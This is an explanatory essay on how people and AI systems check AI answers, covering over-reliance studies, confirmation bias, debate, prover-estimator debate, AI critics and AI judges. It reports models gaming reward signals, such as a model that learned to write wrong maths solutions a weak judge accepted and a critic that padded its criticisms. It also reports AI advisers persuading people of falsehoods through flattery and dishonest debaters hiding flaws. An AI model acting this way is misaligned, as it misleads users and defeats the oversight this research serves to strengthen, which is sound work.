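Knowing how often a system is right would at least let a reviewer decide how far to trust it, but people are poor at working this out for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run scored 47%, about the same as guessing.

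The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who then switched to the model's answer. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

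| The model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive on the fifth question. The students had been unsure about that question, so a third experiment, with 420 students, used the question that each had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it talked 38% of students out of the right answer when its earlier answers had all been right and 48% when they had all been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%.

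The students could detect falsehood to some extent. In their first conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

An assistant that is always wrong is an extreme case. Most AI systems people use are usually right, so some deference is sensible. But feedback is often missing in real work too. An engineer, for example, may wait decades to learn whether a bridge was sound. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also found no benefit from a single AI adviser that might argue for either side. Non-experts' accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% after it, though it improved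 when two AI systems debated.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared people directly with the deference baseline. Participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had already collected the model's answers and chose each person's questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four.

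| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model helped people a great deal, but they would have done better to copy its answers. Each of the 192 people saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. To do better than copying a system that is right 75% of the time, people have to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. Here the ratio was about 2.1.

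Even the 38% figure overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model's replies switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from them. A more capable system may contradict itself less often.

Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

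In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, the participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

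On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a reader confirms can make the conclusion seem more likely. An engineer who confirms nine figures in the footbridge report may feel sure of the tenth, the steel strength, even if it is wrong.

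Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that web research was about as informative as GPT-4 and that people who read the AI's answer first did not benefit from having both.

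People can combine their own judgment with a system's answer by doing their own research first. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time, the system is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 62% of two-choice questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. The person can then spend the remaining time on the 38% where they disagree. Someone who reads the system's answer first and drifts towards it can no longer rely on agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

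### Knowledge that people had and models lacked

In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, published in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up with the wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

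People could produce this pattern by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If a person is certain of 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the person will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. They beat the model without detecting any bad arguments. Once a newer model correctly answers every question the person can answer, this strategy is no better than accepting every answer.

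The reanalysis does not prove that people worked this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the extra messages may not have caused any mistakes. Bowman's team also used a reading-comprehension task, on which the length of the conversation made no difference and people using the model still did better than the model alone. Missing knowledge in the model therefore explains only part of the earlier success.

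### Where combining people and AI helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as an *effect size*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Performance of the combination | Average effect |
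|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – when creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| – when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between creating and choosing is statistically reliable.

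Two tasks studied by one research team illustrate the last two rows. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%. On identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference across the experiments.

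Most of these systems are old by current standards, and Recchia's team points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 on their own show no overall effect in either direction. Results with newer models are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone, and a later trial that found a modest improvement. As AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more reviews will resemble the hotel example, where the person's involvement lowers accuracy.

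### Experts reviewing AI work

Professional knowledge should make errors easier to catch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

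| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses they shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4. Entries are ranges where the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4's advice, so these rates are upper limits on the harm it caused.

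Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians find errors. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The study used 20 cases, and GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four to seven of them in each format, which left few errors for testing whether physicians could find them.

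Experience offers some protection against being misled by wrong answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

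A study of teaching videos produced results close to the worked example of the reviewer who catches half the errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, secretly replaced some of an AI system's ratings of 12 videos with wrong ones, then had 12 people with teaching experience check the ratings. These experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the 80 accurate ratings. Because they objected to wrong ratings 4.4 times as often as to accurate ones, following their verdicts beats accepting every rating only if the system is right less than about 81% of the time. With 75% of the ratings accurate, as in the study, their verdicts would be right 79% of the time. If the system were right 90% of the time, their verdicts would be right only 85% of the time. The experts might also catch fewer natural errors, because the researchers kept only planted errors that people could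 verify from the video.

### Fluent writing and rare errors

Bad writing used to be a sign of bad mathematics. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". Suppose that half of the proofs a journal receives are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written proof is then right 82% of the time. If AI makes 95% of both kinds well written, that figure drops to 50%, the same as for all the proofs received, and an editor who still judges proofs by their writing will accept many more wrong ones.

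In the experiment with confident students, 17% adopted the wrong answer when the model only named it, compared with 42% when the model could argue for it in conversation. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that flattering the student was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

*Over-reliance* means following a system more often than its accuracy justifies. Over-reliance on AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another experiment,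 access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76. Similarly, an engineer who would normally ask for more information before approving a bridge may feel ready to decide once an AI system has given an answer.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A more reliable AI system could therefore reduce the share of errors a reviewer catches while raising the ratio they need to do better than deferring to the system.

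Expecting few errors can have a similar effect on an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked 40 drafts after reading that 3% contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of the reviews, and nine drafts reached the client with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked things up in every review and let no errors through.

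Fatigue makes rare errors even harder to catch. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Watching a dial is duller than reviewing a design, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but keeping review sessions short is an easy precaution.

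Reviewers can also check fewer answers more carefully if a system's stated confidence indicates where its errors are. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human work a system will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to reach a reliability of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

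### Memory, knowledge and incentive

An engineer reviewing a document can miss the mismatch between 275 on page 2 and 355 on page 9 for several reasons, and showing them the two lines side by side can help identify which one applies. If they now see the mismatch, the problem was memory load. If they see it but can't say whether it endangers the bridge, they lack knowledge. If they never opened page 9, they lacked time or a reason to be thorough.

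Memory load explains little in most of these experiments, because a question about physics or a film fits on one screen. It may have played a part in Recchia's second study. Among the first 67 participants, those with GPT-4's list of things to check did slightly worse than those without it (72% versus 74%). The list may have divided their attention, though experts also judged only about 40% of its questions useful.

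A lack of knowledge fits the results better. Students resisted false arguments more often on questions they felt sure about, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI system's output is harder to verify, which means they do less checking on subjects they know little about.

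It is sometimes unclear why people miss a flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. The other reviewers may have read too quickly or may not have understood the method well enough. Pointing each of them to the flawed passage and asking what was wrong with it would have distinguished these explanations.

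Financial incentives help when people already have a better option than following the system. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's bad advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% that people reached without AI or payment. In Recchia's second study, where people judged specialised questions, the last 39 participants earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. They scored 74% to 75%, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

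## Dividing a judgement into parts that people can check

An engineer who can't judge a twelve-page argument as a whole can often judge a single line of it. Several methods of scalable oversight therefore divide a long argument into parts small enough to fit in working memory. This can greatly reduce the checking needed if somebody reliably points to the faulty part.

### Twenty halvings

Suppose an AI system reports that there are 82,026 prime numbers from 1 to 1,048,576. The true number is 82,025. A person who spent five seconds on each number would need about 1,456 hours to find the mistake.

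The person can instead ask for a separate count of each half of the range. The system answers 43,390 for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper half. These add up to 82,026, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong. A second AI system disputes the upper count, and the first system has to split that half again. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 halvings leave a single number, and the person only has to check whether it is prime. At each stage the person compares three numbers, which is within the limit of about four variables that people can relate.

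The same method works for a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. The first system states the result at the midpoint, and the second says which half contains the error. Repeating this on the chosen half narrows the disagreement to one step after 20 rounds.

The saving in work depends on the second system choosing the right half each time. If it points to a half that contains no error, the remaining halvings end at a correct step and the error goes undetected. A system that guessed at every halving would find a single faulty step about once in a million attempts.

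*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related idea called *factored cognition*, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that they can solve in a manageable time. There is no opponent to point out the faulty part, so somebody has to do all the subtasks. A method called *amplification* trains a model to do them, so that the person only has to split the task and combine the answers.

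### How a debate works

In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. They call the two systems Alice and Bob, and the game has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
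4. A person reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the footbridge case, Alice might answer that the bridge can carry the heavier deck. Bob objects that page 2 gives the strength of the steel as 275 megapascals, while page 9 uses 355. Alice replies that the greatest stress is 210, which is below both. Bob then points to a column that would buckle at 197 because its ends can turn. Alice answers that the ends are fixed, so the column would not buckle until 790. The engineer now has to check one symbol on one drawing, which shows whether the ends are fixed or can turn. If they can't tell the two versions of the symbol apart, they still can't judge who is right.

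A full case for the bridge would cover every possible objection and every reply. If each statement had three plausible replies, six turns would produce 729 lines of argument, and the debate follows only one. That line is good evidence about the rest if both systems choose their strongest moves, just as one game between two strong Go players gives even a novice evidence of who is better. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

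Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, gives an idea of how much a debate could achieve. Assume the judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

| What the judge receives | Class of problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P |
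| An answer with evidence | NP |
| An answer and one objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length grows polynomially | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Alice can win such a game if she has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has another good move, and so on to the end. A debate has the same alternating structure.

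The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In the original version, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

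The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. For 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. The judge also has to know which operation that gate should perform, which the 23 bits don't include.

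Irving's team tested a simple form of debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing pixels, the judge favoured the honest one 88.9% of the time. This figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, because it could then change its answer to fit the pixels.

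### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can divide an argument so that it certainly contains a flaw but nobody can locate it. Researchers call such arguments *obfuscated*. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had arisen in debates between people. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), those debates mainly used simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

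Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a divisor between 2 and 89, so she splits that range into intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob wins by pointing to the interval from 80 to 89, which contains the divisor 83.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its divisors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible divisors into intervals as before. Bob knows that one of her claims is false but not which one, so he will almost certainly point to a true one and lose. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

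In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, still divides the argument. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller parts until a person judges the last one. Alice scores only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

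Suppose Alice divides her claim into 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false while giving each part a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

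The drawback of this protection is that Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps and Bob gives each one a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that the whole proof is right. Alice can show that any one step is true, but this gains her only 0.01.

The method therefore works only for *stable* arguments, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. For 100 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100. For a conclusion that depends on what the majority of studies find, when two thirds support it, ρ is only 4. An honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument divided d times. With 20 halvings, ρ is 2 and the guarantee is only about one in two million. The method suits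 conclusions with several independent supports much better than long chains of reasoning. It rejects unstable arguments even if they are true, which is the safer mistake when judging a bridge.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which its authors corrected by changing the definition of stability.

### What happens when people judge debates

Carro and colleagues ran the newest large experiment. Across the full project, they asked 507 participants about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn.

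Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources and answer the judges' questions.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
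|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In both experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate is clearly safer than listening to such an adviser, but these results don't show that it beats deferring to a system that is usually right. In Carro's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.9% of the questions correctly before it saw any debate, so a person who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate matters more if nobody knows whether the system is trying to give the right answer.

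Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro's team weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. After a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level, so an organisation that relied on them would have to settle most questions in some other way.

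Earlier experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges did worse when the adviser was more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues explain that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so made more mistakes when those advisers argued for the wrong answer.

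When a story is hidden from the judge, debaters can quote a sentence from it that settles the question. Carro and colleagues note that results are less consistent when debaters lack this advantage. They cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### AI systems that criticise AI answers

A simpler approach is to have one AI system list the faults in another's answer and let a person check the list. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call the evidence for a specific fault a *witness*. It might be a counterexample to one step of a proof, or an input that makes a program fail. A person who can't judge a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a counterexample works. If it does, the proof is wrong. If no AI system finds a fault, the proof may still be wrong.

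Checking the faults that a critic lists can work better than reviewing every answer. Suppose a system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A critic finds faults in eight of the wrong answers and invents faults in 12 of the right ones. Accepting every criticism gives 86 correct verdicts, fewer than the 90 from accepting every answer. If a person checks the 20 alleged faults and judges 90% of them correctly, the number of correct verdicts rises to 96.

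AI critics find many errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers had people hide mistakes in programs written by ChatGPT. A critic based on GPT-4 caught substantially more of them than paid reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic also invented more problems than the reviewers did. Reviewers who used its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the critic alone.

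The same team ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated flawless answers without seeing any criticism, the rating fell substantially in only 6% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The critic was good at choosing which answers to recheck, but about three quarters of its reports led to no substantial change in the rating.

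In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers written by people. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About 26% of the problems that the AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer had raised. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, lost track of details in long papers with many files, and exaggerated minor problems.

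Some invented criticisms are easy to believe because they are specific. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of papers, and some of them confidently criticised figures they had never received. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), two AI systems checked screenshots of a user interface for design problems. Of the problems they reported, 17% and 18% weren't real, compared with 0% to 14% for human inspectors. An engineer should therefore require a page and line number for every criticism, and check that line before believing it.

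### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, and no single expert can confirm the answer. Suppose an AI system has to choose among five possible causes of a crack in a bridge: a bad weld, a blocked bearing, a sinking foundation, corrosion or overloading. A welding specialist may be sure the weld is sound without knowing what caused the crack.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a system's accuracy from specialists' judgements about their own fields. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field, and a "no" rules out one option.

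Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of these questions on which the system picks the option that the expert ruled out. A system that is right never picks that option. A system that is wrong has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the expert is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The two therefore coincide with probability 1/(K − 1), which gives:

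q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With five options and a q of 0.05, the accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80. Yin and colleagues instead define q as the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, so they write the accuracy as (K − 1)q − (K − 2). In this example their q is 0.95, which gives the same accuracy, 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.80.

The formula holds only if the specialist is chosen at random. If experts choose what to rule out, they may pick obviously wrong options, which a good system will rarely choose. Suppose experts always rule out overloading because the bridge was closed at the time. A system that never blames overloading would then have a q of 0 and an apparent accuracy of 100%, even if it were wrong about every crack.

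Ruling out one option also provides less information than giving the right answer. At an accuracy of 0.80 with five options, researchers need 4.75 times as many of these judgements as correct answers for an equally precise estimate. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing sets of questions and generated the experts' judgements from the known answers. On a set of medical abstracts, the method's estimate of a model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary answers. Specialists sometimes rule out the right answer, so the method still needs a test with real people.

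The result is an average for the whole system, so the engineer can't tell from it whether a particular diagnosis is right, unless a specialist happens to have ruled that diagnosis out. The method also works only if the possible answers can be listed.

### AI judges that share mistakes

People don't have time to judge every debate or check every criticism, so developers often use an AI system as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy held up through much more training. Training on the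 true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers.

In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain complicated faults.

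AI judges don't reliably benefit from debates. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. In 2025, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A developer who checks a new model with another recent one may therefore miss errors that both make.

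The evidence is mixed on how much AI reviewers overlap in the problems they find. Kim's team found that two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into psychology papers and found that different models were "surprisingly uncorrelated" in which ones they caught. These results can both be true, because most of the AI reviewers' criticisms in Kim's study still differed. The second study didn't count false alarms, and it can't show whether all the models would miss some kinds of error that the researchers didn't think to insert.

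Carro's team tested panels of seven AI judges and gave some of the judges false beliefs in advance. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In these identical panels, minority judges that were right gave up their answer more often (16.5%) than those that were wrong corrected theirs (8.6%). The pattern was reversed in panels of different models. Independent votes from different models are therefore a better check than a discussion among copies of one model.

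### Judgements that don't divide

Some faults can't be found in any single part. Suppose a calculation for the footbridge makes ten approximations, each of which lowers the estimated stress by 3%. Together they lower it by 26%, so a reported stress of 210 megapascals means a true stress of about 285, which is more than steel with a strength of 275 can bear. A critic who objects to only one approximation will lose the argument, because a 3% error is harmless. The critic has to object to all ten together, and the engineer has to accept that the errors multiply. McAleese and colleagues point out that real software faults can also be spread over many lines, but they didn't test such cases.

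Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces of evidence combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases. They also worry about debates of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time, because each step may look sound to someone who has lost track of what the argument was meant to prove.

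Judging a whole design is harder still. Specialists may separately approve a footbridge's foundations, beams, ramps and lighting, and the town may still get a bridge that few people want to use. A debater can prove that a ramp is steeper than the regulations allow, but no single line of the plans shows whether the bridge suits its site or is worth its cost. Marro and colleagues list subjective judgements among the tasks their method doesn't suit. Debates and critics can still rule out designs with checkable faults, which leaves the council fewer to compare as wholes.
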